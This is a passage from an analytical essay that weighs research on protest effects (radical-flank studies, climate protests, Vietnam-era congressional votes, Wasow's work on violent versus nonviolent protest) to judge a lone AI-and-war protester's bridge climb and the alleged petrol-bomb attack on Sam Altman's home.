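In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They studied a protest unusually similar to Reichstadter's. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent four days climbing gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and police stopped the traffic underneath. The pollster YouGov surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protest.

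Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The increase was small, and there was no comparison group that had missed the protests. A UN climate summit was under way that week and could have caused some of the increase.

On AI, the obvious moderate group is Pause AI, which works within the law. None of the ten reports mentions it, so their readers had no moderate group to compare him with. Another difference is that Just Stop Oil was already famous and had dozens of people on the gantries. The protest may have helped Pause AI, but the effect would probably have been too small to detect.

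The war's moderate opponents were better known, and included the Democrats who had been forcing votes in Congress for two months. Polls favored their position, so one man's protest on a bridge was unlikely to make them look much more reasonable.

#### Concern about the issue

Protests can also make people worry more about a problem, whatever they think of the protesters. In *Increase in Concerns about Climate Change Following Climate Strikes and Civil Disobedience in Germany* (2024), Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl used 24,535 observations from a long-running German survey to compare people who happened to be interviewed just before a climate protest with people interviewed just after. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after protests, on average. It did not fall significantly in any group they examined, and it rose most where it had been low.

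This is the most encouraging finding for Reichstadter's warning about AI, a subject fewer people had thought about than the war. But many of the German protests were enormous, and all were clearly about the climate. Readers of the average report on the bridge protest learned only that he opposed AI.

#### Votes in Congress

*The War at Home* (2002), an older study by Doug McAdam and Yang Su, compared protests against the Vietnam War with votes in Congress between 1965 and 1973. Congress voted on the war more often after large demonstrations, but fewer votes favoured peace, while the reverse was true after protests with violence or property damage. McAdam and Su could not rule out that some other change in the war drove both the protests and the votes. Even a movement of that size had mixed results, so it would be surprising if a single protester had clearer ones.

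#### One man with two causes

Hardly any published research seems to exist on the effects of protests against AI. The closest studies mostly concern protests about climate change, which had been a familiar political issue for decades before protesters began climbing gantries.

None of these studies tests a protest for two unrelated causes either, which may be where Reichstadter's case differs most. Feinberg and colleagues found that people support a movement when they can identify with the people in it. Fear of superintelligence is not tied to either party in the United States, and a Republican voter who shares it might have listened to a father of two with a physics degree. The same voter was much less likely to identify with someone who wanted to "bring down the Trump regime". Opponents of the war who like using AI had a similar but milder difficulty identifying with him.

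Combining the causes brought his warning about AI to more people. Without the war, he would probably have received much less coverage, as Stop AI usually did. But most of the coverage was about the war, and the combination probably put off some of the people he most needed to persuade.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Three weeks before the climb, at about four in the morning, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt at either place.

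Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins, whose office later prosecuted Kaufmyn, charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Federal prosecutors added firearm and explosives charges. They allege he was carrying a document that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction" from AI.

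His known ties to protest groups are limited. Pause AI said that he had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though one was unclear enough for someone to flag it. Pause AI has an obvious interest in keeping its distance, but its account is specific and includes an awkward detail. The Associated Press did not report any link to Reichstadter.

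Both men seem to have believed that AI could wipe out humanity. Reichstadter acted on that belief by putting himself at risk in public and waiting for the police, whereas prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama tried to kill two people. Readers could still come across the two stories together, because Fox News's article about Reichstadter coming down included a link, partway through, to coverage of the FBI's search of Moreno-Gama's home.

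The attack drew a response from the head of an AI company, which Reichstadter's 30 days without food had not. Within hours, Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to deter the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but urged people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. Federal prosecutors promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism. Pause AI had to explain its connection to the suspect, and the Future of Life Institute issued a statement condemning violence. Most of the attention therefore went to security and the language of AI's critics, and little went to whether their criticisms were right.

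Omar Wasow found a similar pattern in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, particularly when police or mobs attacked the protesters, led newspapers and politicians to talk about civil rights. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked about crime and order instead. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

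In the radical flank experiments, some of the radical tactics that made moderates look better were violent, but participants knew exactly which group had done what. The public may not distinguish a man who posted on Pause AI's forum from Pause AI itself, and companies have little reason to clarify the difference.

*Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, 2015) compared 106 large nonviolent campaigns, some of which had an armed movement fighting for the same goal. The armed movements did not make the nonviolent campaigns more likely to succeed, and fewer people took part in campaigns that had one. A single attacker should affect AI protest much less than an armed movement would, but would probably still make ordinary people more reluctant to join, and Reichstadter's plan depended on their joining.
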